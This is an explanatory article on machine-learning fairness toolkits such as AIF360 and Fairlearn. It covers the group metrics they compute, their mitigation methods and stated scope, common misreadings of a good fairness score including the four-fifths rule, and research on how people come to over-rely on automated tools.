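# Over-reliance on fairness toolkits: what users believe the software does and what it was built to do

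## What fairness toolkits compute and what their makers say they are for

Fairness toolkits are software libraries that compare how a machine-learning model treats different groups of people and offer methods for narrowing the gaps. Researchers began publishing them around 2016, when lenders, employers and courts were already using such models to help make decisions about loans, jobs and sentences. Two of the best known are AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which IBM released in 2018, and Fairlearn, which started at Microsoft in the same year. The toolkits are meant mostly for practitioners, the people who build, test or manage machine-learning systems at work. A toolkit's output is much simpler than the word "fairness" suggests, and some practitioners trust it more than they should. This can lead to over-reliance, which means acting on a result that does not support the action.

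### How a model comes to treat groups differently

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as applicants to interview and applicants to reject. Developers train it on past cases with known outcomes, called labels, and it learns patterns that predict those labels. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* gives the hypothetical example of a company that trains a résumé screener on its employees' job evaluations. If the company has hired few women, the training data will include few women, and the model may be less accurate for them. The facts that predict a good evaluation for men may also predict it less well for women. And if biased managers have given women unfairly low evaluations, a model that predicts those evaluations perfectly will also score women unfairly low.

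Deleting sex or race from the data does not fix this, because other facts carry the same information. *AI Fairness* (Mahoney, Varshney and Hind, 2020), a short guide to IBM's toolkit, describes a Bloomberg analysis of Amazon's same-day delivery. Amazon chose areas by how many Prime members lived there, without considering race, but in six large cities the service left out ZIP codes where most residents were Black, to varying degrees. Deleting the attribute also makes the problem harder to find, because comparing two groups requires knowing who is in each.

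### What goes in and what comes out

A toolkit needs three columns of data, with one row per person. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) lists them as the true label, the model's prediction and a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. The software groups the rows by the sensitive attribute and computes the same statistic for each group. In AIF360, the user also names the favourable outcome (getting the loan, say) and the "privileged" group, which has historically had the advantage. None of these inputs describes where the labels came from or what happens to people after the decision.

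Suppose a model screens 100 job applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the true label records whether each applicant is qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 40 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 28 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 12 |
| Selection rate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.2 |

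The selection rate is the share of a group that the model selects, which is 50 of 100 in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. The true positive rate is the share of *qualified* people it selects, which is 40 of 50 in group A and 28 of 40 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of *unqualified* people it selects, which is 10 of 50 in group A and 12 of 60 in group B. Fairlearn can calculate almost any other statistic by group in the same way. Accuracy is 0.80 for group A and 0.76 for group B.

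A fairness metric reduces such a table to one number. The simplest is the demographic parity difference, which Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* defines as the highest group selection rate minus the lowest. Here that is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The demographic parity ratio divides the lowest rate by the highest, which gives 0.8. A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means equal selection rates. Neither figure uses the true labels. A model that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would select 50 people from group A and 40 from group B and get the same two scores.

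The other common metrics do use the labels. The equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates. It is again 0.1, because a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of selection in group A and a 70% chance in group B. Equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Fairlearn reports the larger of the two gaps as the equalized odds difference. Here the false positive rates are equal, so the difference is also 0.1. The perfect model would score 0 on both metrics.

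AIF360 uses different conventions. It subtracts the privileged group's rate from the other group's, so if group A is privileged, the difference in selection rates is −0.1. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) also defines an "average odds difference", which is the mean of the two error-rate gaps rather than the larger one, and is −0.05 for the same 200 applicants. A newcomer could easily mistake Fairlearn's 0.1 and AIF360's −0.05 for measurements of the same thing.

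With more than two groups, Fairlearn compares only the highest and lowest group values. An example in Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* has 18 people in three groups and an equalized odds difference of 1.0, the worst possible score. That score rests on three people: the two unqualified members of one group, both of whom the model selected, and the only unqualified member of another, whom it rejected.

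Users choose which metric to look at, and AIF360 had 71 at launch and 77 by early 2020. Mahoney and colleagues say the choice should depend on what the user believes about the data. A user who thinks the groups are equally able, and that any difference in the records comes from bias, should look at selection rates, while one who thinks the records reflect real ability should look at error rates. In the example, the user has to decide whether group B really has fewer qualified applicants or whether whoever wrote the labels undervalued them. Fairlearn's maintainers give similar advice.

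The maintainers also warn against the popular use of four-fifths as a general pass mark for selection ratios. Developers borrowed the figure from US federal employment rules, under which a lower ratio can serve as first evidence of illegal discrimination. The example's 0.8 is exactly at that threshold. Outside that legal setting, the maintainers write, the rule "has no validity", and even within it a violation does not prove discrimination.

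IBM's team tried to make AIF360's results easier to read. The toolkit can print a metric with a plain description and its ideal value. Bellamy and colleagues recount that early mock-ups of the online demonstration let people choose their own dataset, attributes and metrics, which overwhelmed even those who knew AI. The final version offered three ready-made datasets, with charts that coloured the range of values "considered fair or biased".

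### Mitigation before, during and after training

Both toolkits also include mitigation methods, procedures that change the data, the training or the outputs of a model to improve a fairness metric.

Reweighing, which AIF360 includes, gives each past case a weight before training and leaves its label and other data unchanged. The weight is the share of cases one would expect to have that combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. With the 200 applicants as training data, 45% are qualified and half are in group B, so one would expect qualified members of B to be 22.5% of all cases. They are 20%, so each of them gets a weight of 1.125, while each qualified member of A gets 0.9. After weighting, both groups are 45% qualified, and the developer trains the model on the weighted data.

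Adversarial debiasing works during training, and both toolkits have a version. The developer trains two models at once. One predicts the label, and the other predicts the sensitive attribute from the first model's predictions. Training adjusts the first model to make its own predictions more accurate and the second model's less accurate, which pushes the first model towards predictions that contain little information about group membership.

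A third approach leaves the trained model alone and changes its decisions. Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer sets a cut-off. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer looks for a separate cut-off for each group. Lowering group B's cut-off until 32 of its 40 qualified applicants pass would raise its true positive rate to 0.8 and close the equal opportunity gap. But any unqualified applicants who pass along with the four additional qualified ones would push group B's false positive rate above 0.2, opening a gap in false positive rates where there was none. *Fairlearn* (2020), the Microsoft white paper that introduced the toolkit, points out that separate cut-offs require knowing each person's sensitive attribute at the moment of decision, and that this information may be unavailable, inappropriate to use or, in some fields, illegal to use.

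Bellamy and colleagues tested AIF360's original nine methods on three public datasets, using the toolkit's own metrics and repeating each test over 25 random splits of the data. On US census income data, with race as the attribute, reweighing improved the fairness metrics with little loss of accuracy. A method that decides borderline cases in favour of the disadvantaged group improved them a lot but reduced accuracy significantly. Two methods aimed at equalized odds changed neither the metrics nor accuracy very much. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records, the results were far less certain. A method's name is therefore a poor guide to what it will do on new data, and the user has to test it.

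It also matters whether the user measures an improvement in the data or in a trained model. In the tutorial by Mahoney and colleagues, a method that edits the training data cuts the gap in favourable outcomes from 10.5 to 5.1 percentage points, and they call the step "very effective". That figure describes only the edited data, since nobody has trained a model at that point. They leave the check on a trained model's accuracy and fairness to a fuller example.

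### Where the toolkits came from and who looks after them

A group at IBM's laboratories in India and New York State built AIF360 as a summer project, according to IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*. The first release gathered techniques from eight published papers. Its makers wanted to move these techniques from research into industry and give researchers a common place to compare them.

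According to its *About Us* page, Fairlearn began as software that Miro Dudík of Microsoft Research wrote to accompany a paper on one mitigation algorithm for yes-or-no classifiers. When Dudík and colleagues tried to bring that work to industry, they found that few practitioners needed it. Most had more basic fairness problems to deal with first, and they commonly wanted a way to measure fairness. Assessment then became a central part of the project.

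Neither toolkit belongs to its original company any more. In July 2020, IBM transferred AIF360 to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's body for open-source AI projects, which hosts it as an "incubation project". Fairlearn adopted neutral governance in 2021 and now lists nine maintainers. Its interactive dashboard, half of the toolkit as Microsoft first presented it, returned to Microsoft and is now part of the company's Responsible AI Toolbox.

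Fairlearn is more actively maintained than AIF360. Its latest release was in June 2026 and AIF360's was in April 2024, according to a list that Fairlearn's maintainers compiled in June 2026. Both have lasted longer than many other fairness projects. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) examined several dozen fairness projects on GitHub and found that 53% went inactive within three years.

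### Intended scope

The makers of both toolkits have set limits on what the software is for. According to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022), IBM restricts AIF360 to allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes (IBM's term for sensitive attributes), while Fairlearn deals with allocation harms and quality-of-service harms.

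The summary is accurate for AIF360 but incomplete. Mahoney and colleagues, two of whom helped build the toolkit, confine it to "a very limited setting". They name the two conditions that Deng and colleagues report and add a third, that the user wants "some sort of statistical or mathematical notion of sameness". Even then, they write, the toolkit is only a starting point for a wider discussion among the people with a stake in the decision. In their closing pages, they describe its tools as addressing "only a narrow sliver of overall fairness issues".

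Other descriptions of AIF360 are looser. Bellamy and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that its metrics concern who gets which benefits and "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". But they also wanted users to get "from raw data to a fair model as easily as possible", and Mahoney and colleagues repeat that promise almost word for word a few pages after restricting the toolkit's use. LF AI's page on AIF360 lists finance, personnel management, healthcare and education as domains and mentions no restriction. A practitioner's idea of what AIF360 is for could therefore depend a lot on which page they read.

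Fairlearn's makers have been more consistent. The 2020 white paper, the 2023 paper and the current documentation all name the same two kinds of harm as the focus. An allocation harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources, and Weerts and colleagues give the example of software that was less likely to recommend Black patients for a care programme than white patients of similar health. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some people, as when image software makes more errors on women with darker skin. According to the user guide, Fairlearn focuses on these harms because they "are easiest to measure". Microsoft wrote in 2020 that Fairlearn cannot mitigate stereotyping, insults or the over- or under-representation of groups, except indirectly, and that it does not focus on broader matters such as justice or due process.

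Fairlearn's maintainers also decline to promise a fair model. Both papers state that nobody can fully "debias" a system or guarantee its fairness, and the user guide avoids the words "bias" and "debiasing" in describing what the software does. In the FAQ, the maintainers write that the mitigation algorithms address only the kinds of unfairness that the supported metrics can quantify. They have no automated tool for recommending a method and no concrete plans to detect bias in datasets, as AIF360 does. They have not yet looked at using Fairlearn on images or text, although its metrics will run on the output of any classifier.

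## What a good fairness score does not establish

A good fairness score means that a calculation on a few columns of data came out well. It does not establish that the model is fair or that its owner is within the law. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* that a system can be biased without producing unfair outcomes, or produce them without being biased. Six inferences from toolkit results sound reasonable, but each can be wrong.

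### "Removing the sensitive attribute makes the model fair"

A model can select racial groups at different rates even if race is not one of its inputs, because other inputs can be correlated with race. Suppose that 90% of group A and 10% of group B live in district 1, and everyone else lives in district 2. The model's inputs include the district but not the group. It selects 60% of applicants from district 1 and 20% from district 2, with the same rates for both groups within each district. Overall, it selects 56% of group A (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 24% of group B (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2), a demographic parity difference of 0.32.

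Dropping the district as well may not close the gap, because the school an applicant went to can reveal much the same thing. The gap also doesn't prove that the model is unfair. If the job involves answering emergency calls in district 1, the employer may have a good reason to prefer people who live there, and the toolkit's input doesn't include that reason.

Leaving out an attribute can also make a model less accurate. Barr and colleagues give the example of predicting who will reoffend. Women reoffend less often than men and also earn less on average, so in data that mixes the sexes, higher income can look like a sign of higher risk, even though within each sex it may well be a sign of lower risk. A model without sex as an input could easily learn the misleading pattern.

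### "Parity on each attribute means parity"

An employer checks its model by sex, then by age, and finds no gap either time. The model could still have made these selections from 400 applicants:

| | Young | Older | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 50% |
| Women | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The demographic parity differences for age and sex are both 0, yet an older man is four times as likely to be selected as a young man, and a young woman is four times as likely to be selected as an older woman. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018) used a similar example, with race and sex, in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. The title refers to drawing electoral districts to favor one party, because the fairness result also depends on how people are divided into groups.

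Fairlearn can compute a rate for every combination of attributes if the user supplies both columns, and the difference then rises from 0 to 0.6. But the user has to think of doing this, and each added attribute leaves fewer people in each combination. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 5,000 people would average about five in each. Kearns and colleagues also proved that checking all the subgroups in a large collection is computationally hard in the worst case, though they built a practical method and tried it on real data. Someone has to decide which combinations matter enough to check, and a score of 0 covers only those.

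### "Mitigation helps the worse-off group"

In the earlier hiring example, the model selected 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. Either selecting ten more people from B or rejecting ten more from A would bring the demographic parity difference to 0. Philosophers call the second option levelling down, because ten people in group A lose their chance of a job and nobody in group B gains anything.

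It can also create a new gap. If all ten people rejected from group A were qualified, the group's true positive rate would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, below group B's 0.7. Fairlearn would report a gap of 0.1 both before and after, although the disadvantage had moved from B to A. AIF360's figure would change sign, from −0.1 to 0.1.

Levelling down is less of a worry when places are scarce. If the employer has exactly 90 jobs to fill, every place that A loses goes to someone in B. Levelling down is a bigger worry for quality-of-service harms, where good results for one group take nothing away from the other. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier is right for 95% of light-skinned patients and 90% of dark-skinned ones. Adding errors for the light-skinned patients would close the gap without improving diagnosis for anyone.

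Even a real increase in group B's selection rate may not benefit its members. A lender that reaches parity by approving people who cannot repay leaves them with debts and a worse credit record. Comparing each group's rate before and after mitigation shows who gained or lost selections, which the difference between the groups' rates does not show. To find out whether selection helped people, someone has to follow them after the decision.

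### "The number is exact"

If a model selects 8 of the 20 people in a group, the software correctly reports a selection rate of 40%. But that is a very rough estimate of how the model will treat the next thousand people. The 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples, runs from about 22% to 61%. If the model had selected 400 of 1,000 people, the rate would be the same, but the interval would be 37% to 43%.

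Comparing two small groups is worse, because both rates are uncertain. If the model selects 10 of 20 people from one group and 8 of 20 from another, the ratio is 0.8. One more selection in the second group makes it 0.9, and one fewer makes it 0.7. Even if the model decided every case by tossing a fair coin, the ratio would be below 0.8 about 46% of the time with 20 people in each group.

Even with the hiring example's 200 applicants, the 95% interval for the gap of 0.1 in selection rates runs from about −0.04 to 0.24, so the data are compatible with no gap. A small sample can also hide a gap. If the model selects 10 of 20 people from each group, the measured difference is 0, but the true rates could still be 30 percentage points apart.

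Fairlearn can estimate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the test data, but only if the user asks for them. These intervals account only for random variation in which cases were sampled. If the test data come from a different population than the one the model will be used on, or the labels are wrong, even a very narrow interval can be centered on the wrong value.

### "The labels are the truth"

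Metrics such as equalized odds measure mistakes about people only if the labels are right. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients, and 40 people in each need extra care. The hospital has no record of need, so the developers label patients "high need" if their past treatment was expensive. In group A, all 40 sick patients had expensive treatment. In group B, only 20 did, because the other 20 had trouble seeing a doctor. A model that predicts the label perfectly has an equalized odds difference of 0, but a hospital that follows its predictions would offer extra care to everyone in group A who needs it and only half of those in group B.

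Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) use a similar hypothetical in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* to warn that blindly applying an equalized odds method can create "an illusion of fairness".

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted future health costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost around $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to it. At the score that led to automatic referral, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Correcting for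 this would have raised the Black share of those referred from 18% to 47%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to have the software predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

A developer who had checked this software against recorded costs would probably have found little wrong. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain why that check is not enough. Developers often want to predict things they cannot observe directly, such as health need or job performance, so they use an observable stand-in. Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for how well a stand-in captures the concept, and they have several ways to check it. One is to ask whether the measure covers the whole concept. Cost does not, because it misses untreated illness. Another is to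 compare the measure with other measures of the same thing, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared the risk scores with counts of chronic conditions. Jacobs and Wallach apply the same checks to fairness metrics, since people disagree about what fairness is and any one metric captures only part of it. The sensitive attribute is also a measurement, because someone has to decide which categories a form offers.

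Mitigation methods can inherit flaws in the data. Akpinar and colleagues built software to test this. The user starts with data assumed to be correct, adds a known bias to the training portion, applies a Fairlearn method, and compares the results on the biased and original data. In one demonstration, they dropped examples from one group and used a method that removes correlations between the sensitive attribute and the other inputs. As they added more bias, the method appeared to improve the model on the biased data, but the model did not get significantly better on the original data.

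Blum and Stangl proved that enforcing equalized odds can recover the best possible model when one group is under-represented in the training data. In simulations, this method needed a lot of data and struggled with other kinds of bias. It cannot succeed in some settings, such as when one group's labels contain more errors than the other's, because the best possible model there does not satisfy equalized odds. The data were synthetic, so the simulations show that these problems can occur, but not how often.

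### "A ratio of 0.8 means legal compliance"

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies "generally" regard a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages one group more than another, but they allow exceptions. A smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.9, which passes the rule, yet chance would almost never produce such a gap. With 20 applicants in each group, a ratio of 0.7 may be due to chance.

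In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue that computer scientists have turned the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, into a definition of the law. American lawyers use "disparate impact" for a body of law on practices that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects. Since a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, researchers have also used the term for a ratio of selection rates with a threshold of 0.8.

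The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out three steps in a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and "consistent with business necessity". If that defense succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

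The ratio is at most a small part of the opening step. Watkins and colleagues point out that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and that even the results of these tests can be disputed. In a 2016 San Francisco case, the opposing experts used different standard tests, and one found no significant disparity while the other found a disparity. The parties can also argue about which population to use for comparison, which for firefighters in Brooklyn might be Brooklyn's or all of New York City's.

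The 2015 definition also divides by the majority group's selection rate, whereas the federal rule divides by the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 60% of a minority group and 40% of the majority, the ratio is 1.5 under the 2015 definition, which is above the 0.8 threshold, but 0.67 under the federal rule. The ratio also depends on which outcome the user calls positive. Selection rates of 98% and 90% have a ratio of 0.92, while the rejection rates, 2% and 10%, differ fivefold.

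In early 2022, Watkins and colleagues looked at seven fairness tools and found that all but Fairlearn suggested the 80% threshold. An AIF360 tutorial on medical spending, which has nothing to do with employment, gave an equivalent threshold as typically desirable for fair predictions. Aequitas applied the range 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics, such as false positive rates, with a promise that a model within that range would "pass" the audit. The documentation for Audit-AI, from the hiring company pymetrics, called four-fifths "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Watkins and colleagues also describe a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none and used AIF360's instead. Apart from this one case, the survey covers what the tools' makers wrote, so it does not establish how many users have drawn legal conclusions from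 a ratio.

Since then, the federal government has largely abandoned this kind of enforcement. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases a lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the disparate-impact theory. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

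In June 2026, the Justice Department's lawyers went further in the Office of Legal Counsel opinion, calling the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional and arguing that they push employers to make decisions by race. The lawyers would let employers presume that their selection procedures are job-related, and would allow claims only against practices that are irrational or arbitrary. The federal personnel office has since removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

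The EEOC plans to rescind them too. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. At last report, in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal was at the White House for review.

The law has not changed. Workers can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws, some of which now require bias audits of automated hiring tools, as the National Law Review article points out. The June opinion does not bind the courts. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that a group of former EEOC leaders called the opinion "legally flawed" and warned that it appears to give employers wide latitude to use untested AI screening. One of them, former chair Charlotte Burrows, wrote about AI tools in *A Labor Day Prescription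 for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) and said that the legal question is the same for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" That question concerns the device's validity, which a ratio of selection rates does not measure.

Mitigation can create legal risks. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cut-offs for different races or sexes on employment tests, which is a serious obstacle to using a method like Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer in hiring. The Justice Department's lawyers would go further and treat even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reading, a developer who adjusts a model until its ratio reaches 0.8 might be creating evidence against the employer. A ratio above 0.8 does not protect an employer from a private lawsuit, although the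 EEOC is now unlikely to act on a lower one.

### Harms that output metrics do not address

A good fairness score would not rule out every harm even with correct labels, large samples and a settled legal standard. A benefits system that wrongly turns away 30% of eligible people in every group has an equal opportunity difference of 0. A system that makes no errors also has a difference of 0, even if its task should not be automated.

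*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five traps that developers fall into when they treat fairness as a property of software alone. The framing trap is to leave out the people and institutions around the model. A court's risk score may have equal error rates and still lead to unequal sentences if judges follow it for some defendants and overrule it for others. The portability trap is to reuse a solution in a setting where it does not fit, as toolkit makers did with the four-fifths threshold.

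The formalism trap is to expect mathematics to settle what fairness means. Barr and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Other researchers disputed that this made the tool biased. The two sides used different metrics, and no calculation could show which metric a court should care about.

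New software can also change the behaviour of the people around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. A manager who used to read every application may start reading only those with high scores. The last trap they describe, the solutionism trap, is assuming that the answer must involve technology. A team can spend months equalising the error rates of a system that predicts which tenants will miss their rent, when it might be better to have no such system. A toolkit's calculations start from a model's predictions, so somebody has usually decided to build the model before anyone uses the toolkit.

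The toolkits can still be useful despite these limits. A narrow measure is good evidence for someone who knows what it leaves out, and a gap that nobody measures can last for years. Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered the problem in the hospital software mainly by comparing two groups, as a toolkit does, but they had a better column of data to compare. Critics worry that a good score will end the discussion too early, and whether it does depends a lot on the person reading it. In the district example, a gap of 0.32 is a good reason to ask what the district has to do with the job, though it does not settle whether the employer should change the model.

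## What counts as relying on a tool too much or too little

Given the same score from Fairlearn, one practitioner might approve the model while another goes back to check the labels. Judging whether either relies on the toolkit too much requires separating four things that people often confuse: what the user believes the tool does, how confident the user is in it, whether the user understands its output, and what the user does with the result.

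### Belief, confidence, understanding and action

Suppose a practitioner tests a hiring model with Fairlearn and gets an equal opportunity difference of 0.02. She knows that this is the gap in true positive rates, but she wrongly believes that Fairlearn has also checked the labels for bias. Her colleague knows what the software checks but could not explain what 0.02 measures. Either of them may be confident or doubtful about the result, but they rely on it only when they act because of it, such as by approving the model.

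Lee and See drew similar distinctions in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with machines such as autopilots. Beliefs about a machine influence trust, which they define as an attitude. Trust can lead to an intention to use the machine, and that intention may lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator who trusts a machine may still not rely on it, for example because there is no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves.

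People also rely on things they do not trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best choice. A practitioner may run AIF360 only because a client asked for it.

Lee and See's sequence has no separate stage for understanding. They were interested in trust mainly as a guide for people who cannot fully understand a machine. With a fairness metric, the user has to interpret a number, and a confident user can easily misinterpret it.

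Experiments confirm that attitudes are a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A survey in which practitioners say they trust a toolkit therefore measures their confidence, and researchers have to observe what practitioners do with the toolkit to find out whether they over-rely on it.

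### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on aircraft and factories. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it, and observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. They used a third term, "abuse", for automating a function without proper regard for its effects on the people who work with it, which they attributed to designers and managers.

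Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. They describe misuse as relying on automation while unknowingly violating "critical assumptions", which fits fairness toolkits well. An equalized odds difference, for instance, is calculated on the assumption that the labels are right. Most of the mistaken inferences from a good score involve an assumption of this kind.

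The idea of abuse puts some of the responsibility on people other than the user. A manager might require a selection ratio of 0.8 before releasing any model and give the engineers an afternoon to reach it. An engineer who adjusts the model until it passes has over-relied on the ratio, but the manager's rule left few other options. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

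Lee and See consider trust appropriate when it matches what the machine can do, a match they call calibration. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. With fairness toolkits, confidence can also exceed the user's understanding. Someone who is sure a model is fair because "the number is low", but cannot say what the number compares, is overconfident even if the toolkit is excellent.

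Calibrating trust is harder with a fairness toolkit than with an autopilot. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust: how well a machine performs, how it works, and what its designers meant it for. People also infer one from another, they note. A fairness toolkit's arithmetic is very reliable, but its intended scope is narrow. A user who has seen hundreds of correct calculations could reasonably trust the arithmetic and then, with much less reason, assume that the tool suits the problem. That mistake can be harder to notice than a machine failure, because the toolkit gives no error message when a metric is wrong for the case.

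### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of this bias, overlooking problems that a system has failed to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. A practitioner who never asks about disability because they found no gap by sex or age would be making the first mistake. One who deploys a "mitigated" model without testing it could be making the second.

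Most of the recent evidence comes from other tasks. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect AI advice in only 40% of cases, and explanations did not significantly change that figure.

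Bengio and colleagues report that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, so these numbers can't be assumed to apply to fairness toolkits. The experiments still make over-reliance on toolkits more plausible, especially where checking a score takes extra work, such as finding out who wrote the labels.

### Two ratios for reliance on advice

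A wrong final answer does not prove that the tool misled anyone, because the person might have been wrong without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide first, show them the advice, and let them decide again. They then calculate two ratios.

Relative AI reliance measures how often people who start out wrong switch to the right answer when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance measures how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

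Suppose a reviewer judges 100 cases with a tool's help:

| First answer | Tool's advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Right | Right | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The reviewer's relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75, and the relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. Schemmer and colleagues would count the 10 cases where the reviewer failed to switch as under-reliance and the 12 where the reviewer failed to keep the original answer as over-reliance. The last two rows affect neither ratio, because when the reviewer and the tool agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the tool or on their own judgment.

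A perfect judge of the advice would score 1 on both ratios. Someone who always followed the tool would score 1 and 0, and someone who never did would score 0 and 1. Someone who switched at random in three-quarters of disagreements would score about 0.75 and 0.25. The reviewer's 0.40 is a little better than this 0.25, so they have some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the tool together do better than either would alone. The reviewer was right in 50 cases before seeing the tool's advice and 68 after, while the tool was right in 70. The advice helped a lot, but the reviewer's reliance was not appropriate by this definition, because following the advice every time would have been slightly better.

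The ratios are easy to misread. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. The 100 participants who got advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of about 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.72, so they switched to right advice about 30% of the time and gave in to wrong advice about 28% of the time. They seem to have mostly kept their first answers, whether the AI was right or wrong, and their accuracy fell slightly after the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%. The researchers nonetheless took the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice "to a high degree".

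Measuring reliance requires both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because a change that improves one ratio can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the first and lowered the second.

Researchers have not agreed on these definitions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis surveyed, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' definition, ten used an older one that counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, and two used a third scheme that separates helpful from harmful influence. On the older definition, the reviewer over-relied in 22 of the 30 cases where the tool was wrong, or 73%. On Schemmer and colleagues' definition, it was 12 of 20, or 60%. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates between studies has to check which definition each one used.

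### Why the ratios fit fairness toolkits poorly

Fairlearn correctly measures a demographic parity difference of 0.1 for the 200 applicants in the hiring example. The practitioner had no initial answer to abandon, and the tool gives no advice that they could override. Any error comes afterwards, when someone concludes from the 0.1 that the model discriminates, or from the corresponding ratio of 0.8 that the employer is safe from a lawsuit.

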